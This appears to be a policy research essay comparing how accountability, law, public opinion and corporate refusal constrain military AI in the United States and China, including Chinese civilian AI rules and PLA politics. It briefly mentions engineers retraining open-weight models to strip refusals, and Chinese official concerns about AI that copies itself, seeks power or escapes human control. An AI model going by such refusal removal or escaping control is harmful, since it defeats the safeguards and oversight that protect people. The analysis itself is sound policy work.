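The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is also not required by statute, so the memorandum's wording would allow the board to waive it, though the committees would presumably have to be notified. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and reports that the memorandum "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The public text does not mention that requirement, but it directs the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with Hegseth's strategy, which would give officials a reason to weaken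 the requirement.

The limits that Congress did write into law are harder to remove, but they are easy to weaken by cutting the staff and funding behind them. The law requires weapons to undergo field tests in realistic combat conditions, yet Steckler reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), Congress's auditors found that the office overseeing the Pentagon's use of AI was 70 percent understaffed and that nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished.

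Orders to adopt AI faster are weak evidence that militaries are doing so. The 30-day target covers commercial models, which reach users as software, so meeting it would reveal little about whether a brigade has changed how it fights.

### What Congress slows

Congress can do more when the Pentagon needs a new law or new money. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. A new command of that rank needs legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the project's leaders plan to confer with Congress by the end of December, name a commander by 7 January and have the command working by October 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".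 Without legislation, the command could therefore lack some powers but still do most of its work.

Control over spending gives legislators more leverage. Jack Shanahan, the general who set up the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told Steckler that he left a meeting with a House spending committee feeling as if someone had "punched [him] in the face for 30 minutes". The members wanted a line-by-line account of a budget that he needed for experiments. For more than a decade, Congress has stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, to pay for a drone that could better survive jamming. Legislators from both parties kept the Littoral Combat Ship programme going to protect manufacturing jobs.

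These are real accountability limits, because elected politicians imposed them on the executive. But the members were protecting jobs, existing equipment and their control over spending, not acting on moral objections to machines that kill.

### Whether a company can refuse

Of the accountability limits on military AI, defence-technology executives complain most about a company's freedom to say no, which Anthropic has tested. The company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with measures that included moving to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Arms Control Association calls this response unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

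As with Project Maven in 2018, one company's refusal mainly changed which company did the work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, and Steckler reports that both then faced criticism and resignations from staff. Google had already dropped its ban on AI for weapons in 2025.

Under a presidential memorandum the White House issued in June, security agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its principles, one of which is that no company should be able to switch off or limit an AI system that troops depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely consider this a response to the Anthropic case. Agencies can grant themselves exceptions of up to a year.

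The US government seems to need its AI suppliers, even one it is fighting in court. PureSource News reported in June that the administration had cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and that the company had challenged the decision in two lawsuits. The same report described a waiver that let the National Security Agency keep using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

An American company can therefore refuse, and it can sue when the government punishes it. Anthropic suffered heavily for refusing, and its two exclusions were narrow. They did not obviously cover software that drafts target lists for people to approve, which is what the armed forces were using its model for in the war with Iran.

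### Eight barriers, sorted

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research group GovAI, identified the eight barriers partly through interviews with officers, officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers. He does not compare regime types, so the last column of this table is an inference from his evidence.

| Barrier | Evidence from the United States | In an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
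| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | Shared |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, long after units had begun leaving the drones behind | Shared, and worse where officers dare not report failure |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Shared |
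| Political obstacles | Google's staff protested, and legislators protected old ships and aircraft | Mostly absent, though state arms firms can also lobby |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer puts the cost of building drones in America at 100 times the cost abroad, because of limits on Chinese parts | Much lighter for China, while Russia has to obtain AI chips through grey markets |
| Testing and evaluation | The law demands realistic field tests | A ruler can skip the tests, but the faults remain |
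| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat | Shared, and worse where a ruler stops units from sharing data |
| Oversight | Crews have waited from five minutes to an hour for clearance to fire | Legal checks are weaker, but a ruler may insist on more approvals |

Political obstacles are the only ones that would mostly disappear under an autocrat. Testing would partly disappear too, but with drawbacks. Steckler uses "oversight" to mean the approvals inside the chain of command that any mission needs, such as a risk assessment, a briefing and permission to fire, rather than scrutiny by courts or Congress. Pilots described five-minute waits in Iraq in the early 2000s and waits of up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The law of war was the same in both places, and the difference came from the rules of engagement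 that commanders and politicians chose.

The Biden administration wanted the Replicator drone programme to move quickly, and nobody outside government tried to stop it. Two officials who worked on the programme blamed its problems on how the Pentagon ran it. Because the money went through the individual services, the team had to use the services' existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, many of them Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition.

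Those who hold the fewer-constraints view can reasonably reply that bureaucracy in a democracy is partly a result of past public accountability. According to Steckler, each cost overrun or failed programme led to new rules, until the Pentagon's staff learned to value compliance above everything else. There might have been fewer rules if reporters and committees had not made scandals of the overruns.

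The argument is fair, but the long history of failed reform counts against it. Successive administrations have tried to simplify military purchasing, usually with the backing of Congress, and an Army history covering 1960 to 2009 found only minor improvements. If outside scrutiny were the main cause of the complexity, purchasing should have become simpler when administrations and Congress pushed for it.

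Steckler also expects political obstacles to be among the first barriers to fall in an all-out war with a country such as China, and shortages of batteries, rare earths and cheap chips to last longest. Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. Accountability limits seem to be weakest in all-out war, the situation that worries people most.

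### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

In the first 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI targeting software. According to a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official cited by Steckler, analysts processed fewer than 100 targets a day before the software was introduced. The official said that computer vision, which picks out objects in images, raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

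The strikes averaged about 340 a day, far fewer than 5,000. Finding targets was evidently no longer the bottleneck, so the limit must have been aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of targets worth hitting. No law or outside body kept the software out of the campaign, although a democracy was fighting a war of choice.

After an airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, the US military opened a formal investigation. Steckler does not attribute that strike to AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, insists that they follow the law of armed conflict "to a T". Such an inquiry may change how commanders use the software in the next war, but it did not slow the software's adoption in this one. Steckler concludes that faster targeting brought no strategic success in the campaign.

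### What the public will accept

Voters might restrain military AI even where lawyers don't. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three ranged from identifying targets for air strikes to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human involved.

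Average support across the six uses was above the midpoint of the scale in every country. People everywhere preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones and gave the fully autonomous lethal system the least support, though that system scored below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defensive weapon, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. A one-point rise in that belief went with a 0.45-point rise in support, compared with 0.17 points for a one-point rise in hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, though it clearly lowered support for the autonomous weapon. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to its military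 use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear falling behind a rival, but can't test this with their data.

Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the other countries, and the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller there. Taiwan is a democracy, so the Chinese result does not clearly reflect an authoritarian system. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within each country. Chinese respondents may also be careful about criticising their army to a pollster.

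On this evidence, public opinion could become a strong constraint on autonomous weapons but only a weak one on nearly all other military AI. It is hard to find an American system that public opinion has stopped. Project Maven continued after the protest at Google and later supplied the targeting software for the Iran war. Groups such as Human Rights Watch have campaigned for years against "killer robots", but the weapons they oppose remain legal. The Iran war and the Anthropic dispute came after the survey, so opinion may have hardened since.

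### Votes at the United Nations

If regime type decided how much restraint a state would accept, democracies and autocracies should take different positions on autonomous weapons internationally. The first two rows of this table show votes in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on resolutions calling for more work towards rules on autonomous weapons. The third shows the result of a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

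| Vote or declaration | Result | Autocracies that held back | Democracies that held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN committee, November 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against; China abstained | Israel abstained |
| UN committee, November 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against; China abstained | The United States and Israel voted against |
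| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states signed | China did not sign | The United States did not sign |

The countries named are the main military powers and the states that voted no. Others also abstained or declined to sign. In 2024, only autocracies voted against the resolution. The United States supported it, but a year later voted with Russia. The United States also endorsed the document from the Seoul summit, but at the next summit, in A Coruña, neither it nor China endorsed the document.

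Most autocracies supported the 2025 resolution. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, and fewer than 46 countries of any kind failed to vote yes. States with large programmes of their own resist rules and other states favour them, whatever their form of government. China is a partial exception, since it abstained and has made pledges about human control.

None of these texts is legally binding. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) previewed a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, where states were to consider what could form the basis of an agreement. Two days after the conference closed, *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026) reported that 13 years of UN talks had produced no binding rules. Democracies and autocracies are both still subject to the general laws of war, but no treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons.

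### Are European democracies more constrained?

One could object that the United States is the wrong democracy to study, because it is the most powerful and its checks on the executive have recently weakened. European governments signed the A Coruña declaration, and European respondents distinguished most sharply between lethal and non-lethal AI.

Their written policies also sound stricter, but the wording leaves as much to interpretation as the American phrase does, and governments can change these policies too. According to a comparison in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, British forces work under "appropriate human oversight", and the wider British framework refers to "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. The European Union's AI Act, the strictest general AI law in any large group of democracies,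 exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The best evidence that public accountability can hold back military AI in democracies predates the current wave of AI. Germany leased Heron TP drones from Israel in 2018, but the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to let the military arm them. Parliament's budget committee approved the weapons only in April 2022. The legislature, worried in part about a slide towards autonomous killing, delayed a specific military system by several years, and no American example is as clear.

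The approval came less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The constraint was real, but it gave way once the threat grew, much as the capacity view predicts. Smaller budgets and defence industries split among many countries could also explain Europe's slower pace. The claim that democracies face accountability limits on military AI therefore has some support in Europe but much less in the United States, the democracy analysts usually have in mind when they compare speeds with China.

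### What would settle the point

The most useful evidence would be the Pentagon's reports to Congress under Directive 3000.09, which cover approvals, deployments and waivers. They would show how often senior reviewers have rejected or delayed a weapon. If reviewers have almost never done so, the best-known American constraint on autonomous weapons has been close to a formality. The text of the updated directive, if released, would show whether the review is still required.

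A second kind of evidence would be a record of how long programmes were delayed and why. For a sample of programmes, an auditor could compare the months each spent waiting for Congress, a court or an unwilling supplier with the months it spent waiting for contracts, tests, parts and trained crews. Replicator suggests that the second figure would be much larger, but it is a single programme.

The 2026 changes also test how much the Pentagon's internal rules held back its use of AI. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how much units use AI and how quickly they deploy it. If use of every kind of system rises quickly over the next two years, the rules he removed were holding the forces back. If units take up software within weeks while drones still wait for factories and trained operators, the rules mattered less than he thought. Anthropic's lawsuits are a better test of outside checks. If a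 final ruling allowed the government to punish a supplier for setting limits, American companies would have little more practical freedom to refuse than companies in countries without that freedom.

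## Chinese AI rules and whether they reach the military

China regulates civilian AI, but nearly all of those rules do not apply to the armed forces. A Chinese company must register a chatbot with the government and make it uphold "Core Socialist Values", so it is wrong to say, as some do, that nothing restrains AI in China. The Pentagon publishes its main policy on autonomous weapons, which outsiders can then debate, but China publishes almost none of its military rules. People who compare the two countries therefore often reason from China's civilian rules instead.

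### What a civilian developer must do

China has no general AI law. Its regulators write separate rules for each technology as it spreads, an approach that The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview, calls "small-incision". The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices online speech. The rules build on one another, so a company that launches a public chatbot has to comply with several sets of them.

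The oldest set of rules has covered recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Under the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina), a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people has 10 working days after launch to file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and its own assessment of the algorithm. The CAC or its provincial branch then has 30 working days to check that the file is complete and issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app. The company must also carry out a security assessment. The CAC, the police and the telecommunications and market regulators can inspect the company and order changes. Fines are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), but officials can also suspend the service's updates.

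Rules on "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, images, audio and video, followed in January 2023. Providers must verify users' real names, manage what users produce and label synthetic content. According to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights laws, firms that supply the underlying technology must file as well, and nobody may use technical means to remove the labels.

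The interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover development as well as deployment. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's text, require developers to obtain training data lawfully, train the workers who label it and spot-check their work. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain the model and report the incident. Inspectors can demand an explanation of where the data came from and how the algorithm works. An earlier draft would have required all providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version requires an assessment only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people.

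Since September 2025, the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has also required companies to mark AI-generated content with a label that users can see and an identifier hidden in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden identifier. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the rules with three other agencies, including the police ministry.

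Regulators have added a good deal in 2026:

- **January:** An amended Cybersecurity Law came into force. One new article promises state support for AI research and stronger monitoring of risks, without giving developers detailed duties.
- **March:** Ten agencies issued rules that make universities, research institutes and companies put risky AI projects through an ethics committee.
- **May:** The CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).
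- **July:** Rules on companion chatbots took effect. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly users.
- **September:** A standards committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, covered that month. Earlier versions were advisory.

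Enforcement has become stricter too. In April the CAC began a national campaign against companies that had skipped filing, neglected labels or spread false AI-generated information. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the regulator can take down public services that have not filed.

Civilian developers in China do face constraints, but few of these are accountability limits, because the executive writes the rules, inspects the companies and punishes them. Chinese courts hear AI cases on matters such as copyright, voice cloning and false statements by chatbots, but the defendants are companies.

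### Where the rules stop

Article 2 of the generative AI measures limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The article doesn't mention the armed forces, but the measures don't cover a headquarters that uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports, or a company that builds a model only for the PLA, because neither offers a service to the public.

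The algorithm rules and the deep-synthesis rules cover "internet information services", which again excludes software on a closed military network. Article 2 of the *Regulations on the Indepth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) also defers to any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise. The companion-chatbot rules are similarly limited. Their draft covered only services to the public and excluded companies' in-house use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

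Two broader statutes deal with the military directly. Article 54 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) assigns the Central Military Commission, the Party-led body that commands the PLA, to write separate rules on military data. Article 79 of CSET's translation of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) does the same for military networks. Only the data law adds that the commission must write its rules "in accordance with this Law". That condition has little force because no civilian regulator or court has an obvious way to enforce it against the commission, which is chaired by Xi Jinping, who also leads the Party.

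The practical effect depends on who uses a system and who built it:

| System | Civilian rules that apply |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot that officers also happen to use | All the rules on public services |
| A version of that chatbot adapted for the PLA alone | No filing, content or labelling rules; the developer may owe an ethics review |
| Software that the PLA writes and runs on its own networks | No rules on public services; the commission's own rules on data and networks |
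| Target-recognition software that a company builds for a drone | No filing, content or labelling rules; the developer may owe an ethics review |

Exemptions like these are common. The European Union's AI Act has one, and the Pentagon, like the Central Military Commission, writes its own policy, but Congress and the public can read the Pentagon's.

### The ethics reviews, a possible exception

Ethics review is the one civilian requirement that might apply to weapons research. China introduced it for science in general in 2023, in measures issued by ten bodies, including the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee. CSET's translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) lists the research that needs review, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger human life. Autonomous weapons seem to fit that description.

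The procedure looks demanding. An institution doing sensitive AI research must set up a committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the institution. The committee can reject a project, and approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Certain projects then go to a second panel of at least five experts, none of them from the first committee.

The 2026 version for AI adds questions similar to those asked in weapons testing. Reviewers must ask whether the system can handle extreme situations and interference, and whether users can control and intervene in it, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. State-owned companies under the central government submit high-risk projects to the ministry responsible for them. China's largest arms manufacturers are among these companies.

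However, there are three reasons to doubt that these reviews reach arms companies. No public record shows a weapons project going through such a review. The 2023 measures say only that matters involving national security and state secrets should follow the relevant laws, which leaves room for a separate channel. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Ethical Review and Service Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology (Trial)* (2026) lists ten bodies, none of them military. The commission may now run its own process, or the drafters may never have meant the AI rules to cover defence work. Even if the reviews do reach arms companies, the first committee sits inside the institution that wants the project to go ahead.

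Chinese law also limits companies' ability to stay out of security work. Network operators must give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and data holders must cooperate when those agencies need their data. These articles do not mention the PLA, but they make a public refusal like Anthropic's hard to imagine.

### Testing and ethics inside the PLA

Some PLA rules are public in outline. In February 2022, new regulations on testing military equipment came into force under an order from Xi. State media described performance tests, then operational tests before full adoption, then assessment of equipment already in service. Published summaries did not cover how the PLA applies this to software that changes every few weeks. The requirement that equipment pass realistic trials is similar to one in American law, but outsiders cannot learn how often PLA testers fail a system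 or how often a commander overrules them.

The PLA had published no official policy on AI ethics when Mark Metcalf, a China specialist at the University of Virginia, surveyed its writings in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022). He explained that the PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets and that making policy recommendations is the Party's prerogative. A researcher worried about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people will therefore summarise Western scholars who share the worry, and readers have to infer the researcher's own views from what is summarised.

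Military ethics in China is also a political subject. PLA texts root it in Marxism and Xi's thought, and they teach that good conduct follows from obeying the Party. Metcalf expected writing on AI to sound the same and found that it didn't. None of the articles he read on military AI ethics discussed the Party, and most of their concerns would be familiar in Washington or Geneva:

- A 2020 article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that designers, managers and users would all share responsibility for a faulty weapon, so that nobody clearly had it. It also feared that cheaper wars would become more frequent.
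- Specialists at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, asked in 2019 who would answer for a civilian target destroyed by mistake. They also worried that commercial AI systems might leak data about PLA personnel, and that a superintelligence might one day enslave humanity.
- Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, with PLA funding, argued in 2021 that the best available weapon combines human judgment with automation. All their references were to foreign publications.

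Metcalf concluded that the PLA's main difficulty is what he calls "autonomy or control". The Party demands absolute control of the armed forces, but an operator who launches an autonomous weapon gives up control of it at some point, and Metcalf reported that PLA doctrine did not accept this. A 2021 *PLA Daily* column left the question open, presenting one writer who expected unmanned systems to do nearly all the fighting and another who argued that people must stay in command. The doctrine Metcalf describes is a political-control limit because it protects the Party's command, though it may sometimes protect civilians as well.

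This evidence is limited because it consists of articles by researchers and political officers, not orders to units, and because it dates from 2019 to 2022, before large language models became widely available. More recent Chinese writing is at least as enthusiastic as it is cautious. Yuan reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese analysts see AI as a historic chance to "overtake on a curve", meaning to pass the United States while the technology is changing, though they also debate the risks of using it in nuclear forces.

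### The autonomous weapons China would ban

China presents itself abroad as an advocate of restraint. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons. The paper calls on states to make new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, reduce civilian casualties and prevent misuse. It also asks them to "observe national or regional ethical norms", which in practice lets each government decide what those norms are. Such documents set no standard by which a weapon could be rejected, and Metcalf cites a description of them as "more aspirational than actionable".

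China's position on autonomous weapons is more specific. In April 2018 its delegation told UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose a ban on developing them. A Chinese paper for the same talks gave such weapons five characteristics:

1. The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
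3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Most analysts read the paper as banning only weapons that meet all five conditions, and on that reading it bans almost nothing. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds and attacks targets without a radio link, so it meets the first two conditions and perhaps the third. But it looks for particular kinds of target, and nothing suggests that it learns new abilities in flight, so it seems to fail the last two. Israel's Harpy attacks only radar transmitters, so it falls outside the ban too. The fourth condition, that a weapon cannot distinguish between targets, makes the ban nearly redundant, because the law of war already forbids such weapons.

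In 2022 China refined the idea by separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them at any time. If China applied that requirement to its own forces, it would rule out drones that keep flying after losing their radio link. No public document shows that the PLA applies it.

The American and Chinese positions are hard to compare because the two countries define autonomous weapons differently. The Pentagon uses a broad definition and bans none of the weapons it covers. China proposes a ban but defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban might never apply, so its diplomats can support a prohibition while the PLA develops the same weapons as its rivals. China has also abstained in recent UN votes on the subject.

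### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest Chinese commitment on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The United States, Britain and France had made that commitment in 2022. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, so Xi moved towards a position Washington had asked for.

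The Lima statement is one sentence in the White House's account of the meeting. It isn't a treaty, and neither government can inspect the other's command systems. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still filter warnings of an incoming attack, estimate what the enemy intends or recommend a response, and a leader with six minutes to decide might have little chance to question any of it. Yuan's paper discusses AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which the Lima wording leaves open.

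Xi also gave up little by making the promise, because any leader who guards his own authority would want to keep that decision for himself. The promise still matters, because a commitment that matches a ruler's own interests is more likely to last, and this one shows that China will sometimes publicly accept a limit without Congress, courts or voters to impose it.

### What the rules do and don't imply

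Some people infer from China's strict civilian rules that its military must be cautious too. The inference has some support, because Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The CAC's safety framework of September 2024 mentioned AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, and in July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". China's deputy UN ambassador urged governments in September to approach military AI cautiously. Officials who hold these views may well want safeguards in the PLA, and companies that learn to test civilian models could apply the same skills to military work.

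But the binding rules were mostly written for other purposes. The filing requirement applies to services that can sway opinion or mobilise people, so it would not cover a missile. The government regulates chatbots to protect its hold on public debate, which shows that it can make companies obey, but not that it will make its generals slow down. The scope clauses and the two statutes suggest that it won't, because their drafters deliberately kept military systems outside the civilian regulators' authority.

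The lack of public military rules does not mean there are none, either. The data law and the cybersecurity law both require the Central Military Commission to write rules, and the testing regulations show that it does write some. An army that treats its AI plans as state secrets would keep its AI rules secret too. The Party also has strong reasons to regulate who may launch which weapons, whether or not outsiders can see the rules.

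Secret rules are still weaker than public ones in one respect, because the commission can waive them without telling anyone, and no journalist or legislator can ask why. American officials who waive the review in Directive 3000.09 must tell Congress. On accountability, the evidence supports the common belief that the PLA faces fewer limits than American forces do, but it does not establish that the PLA faces fewer constraints in total.

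The evidence from China partly supports all three views of how governments behave. Civilian rules exempt the armed forces, as the fewer-constraints view predicts, although democracies have similar exemptions. Metcalf's finding about Party control fits the different-constraints view. The testing regulations look like those of any large army, which is consistent with the capacity view.

### Do content controls slow military use?

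China's content controls do not apply to models that the public can't use, so they could plausibly slow the PLA, but only indirectly. Companies that serve the public have to remove political material from their training data, partly by hand, according to DPEX Network's *China's AI Regulation Shift*. That work takes money and engineers from other tasks, and a military version of a commercial model is built on the cleaned data.

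The damage would depend on how the software is used. Removing criticism of the Party from a training set doesn't make software worse at recognising a ship or scheduling fuel deliveries, but it might well make a model worse at predicting how Taiwanese voters would respond to a blockade, or at telling an officer that a campaign is failing. Analysts who rely on such a model could get a flattering picture without knowing it. That would make military AI less reliable without delaying it.

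The PLA can also get around the problem. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so military engineers can retrain them on their own material and remove refusals. They can do the same with foreign models that have published weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence.

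Secrecy rules probably hinder military use of AI more than content rules do. Both Chinese statutes require anyone handling state secrets to obey separate secrecy laws, which makes it risky to connect a commercial model to classified files. The military specialists who worried in 2019 about leaks through commercial AI were describing the same obstacle. American forces face it too, and it is one of the "blockers" on Hegseth's list.

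### Evidence to look for

The most direct evidence would be the rules that the Central Military Commission has written under the data and cybersecurity laws, if they were published or leaked. Even their dates of issue would help, because rules that predate the current wave of AI would suggest that the commission has not adapted them to it, while a recent text on AI would show that it had.

Tender documents could show whether civilian rules reach the PLA's suppliers. If military buyers asked bidders for proof of an ethics review, the 2023 measures would have had an effect beyond civilian research. A tender requirement that an operator confirm each attack would be better evidence of PLA practice than speeches in Geneva.

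If China passes an AI law, its scope clause would also help show whether the country's AI rules reach the military. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft. An explicit military exemption would only confirm the present position, but a clause giving a civilian body some say over military AI would change it.

In Geneva, China could drop its conditions that a banned weapon must be indiscriminate and able to evolve. The ban would then cover weapons that armies want, and China would give something up by supporting it. On nuclear weapons, Beijing's next step would be to say whether human control extends to the early-warning and decision-support systems that inform a leader, and to accept that the same question applies to American systems.

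## Whether distrust of officers pushes rulers towards automation or away from it

The Party's demand for absolute control over the PLA could push Chinese military AI towards more automation, as Work's hypothesis suggests, or towards less, as Talmadge's account of coup-proofing suggests. Both assume a ruler who distrusts his army, so evidence of that distrust does not show which one is right.

### Substitution and obstruction

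The *substitution* argument is that a ruler who thinks his officers may plot, disobey or fight badly will replace some of them with machines, which can't conspire against him. He buys weapons that act on orders from headquarters, and software that gives his own staff the analysis he used to need generals for. On this view, he automates more than a leader who trusts his army, and fewer people stand between an order and a strike.

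The *obstruction* argument holds that the same ruler will undermine his own military AI. He can't supervise software that picks targets faster than he can follow, and whoever runs it might turn it against him. So he insists on approvals, which use up the time the software saves, and he stops units from sharing data, which leaves the software with little to work from. His officers are afraid to disappoint him, so they send up reports that please him, and the software treats those reports as fact. He ends up with expensive systems that work slowly or give bad advice.

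Both arguments have gaps. Machines need people to program, maintain and launch them, so a ruler who replaces officers has to trust engineers and technicians instead. A few people controlling an automated force might also be more dangerous to him than thousands of officers who would all have to agree to rebel. The obstruction argument depends on officers being the software's only source of information about the army, but sensors can supply some of that information directly.

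A ruler may also distrust his officers' loyalty or merely their competence. If he doubts their competence, he has reason to give them better software at every level, whereas a ruler worried about loyalty will want the software kept at headquarters, where it won't make any colonel more capable. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that continuing corruption among senior officers could lead the PLA's leaders to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyal ones. Most of the evidence from China, however, concerns competence.

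### The purge of the Central Military Commission

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Zhang Youxia had fought in the 1979 border war with Vietnam and was the most senior officer with combat experience. Xi had appointed six officers to the commission under him in 2022, and five of them are now gone. Jaehwan Lim (2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the one who remains, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

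The Party expelled both men in September. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that they were accused of forming cliques, being disloyal to the Party and taking huge bribes to help others win promotion. Lim had written in August that Xi could fill the commission's empty seats at a single session of the Central Committee, and that his failure to do so suggested he was willing to accept the vacancies. The Central Committee met in late October, confirmed the purges and raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), but he remained the commission's only member besides Xi. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), does not expect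 a full commission before the Party congress in late 2027.

The picture is less stark lower down. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts and temporary ones nearly half. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior roles. The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported that by November observers had identified the new theatre commanders from insignia and seating arrangements at a meeting in Beijing. Outsiders who rely on such clues to identify commanders will not easily find out how far Xi trusts those officers.

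The purge is the best available sign of distrust because of the charge of disloyalty, but the Party chose to publish that charge, and the real problem may have been bribery for promotions. Lim calls the reasons uncertain, and some analysts think both men had argued with Xi over how fast the army could modernise. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt officers makes the army more effective. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute thought Xi accepted short-term disruption to improve discipline and readiness later.

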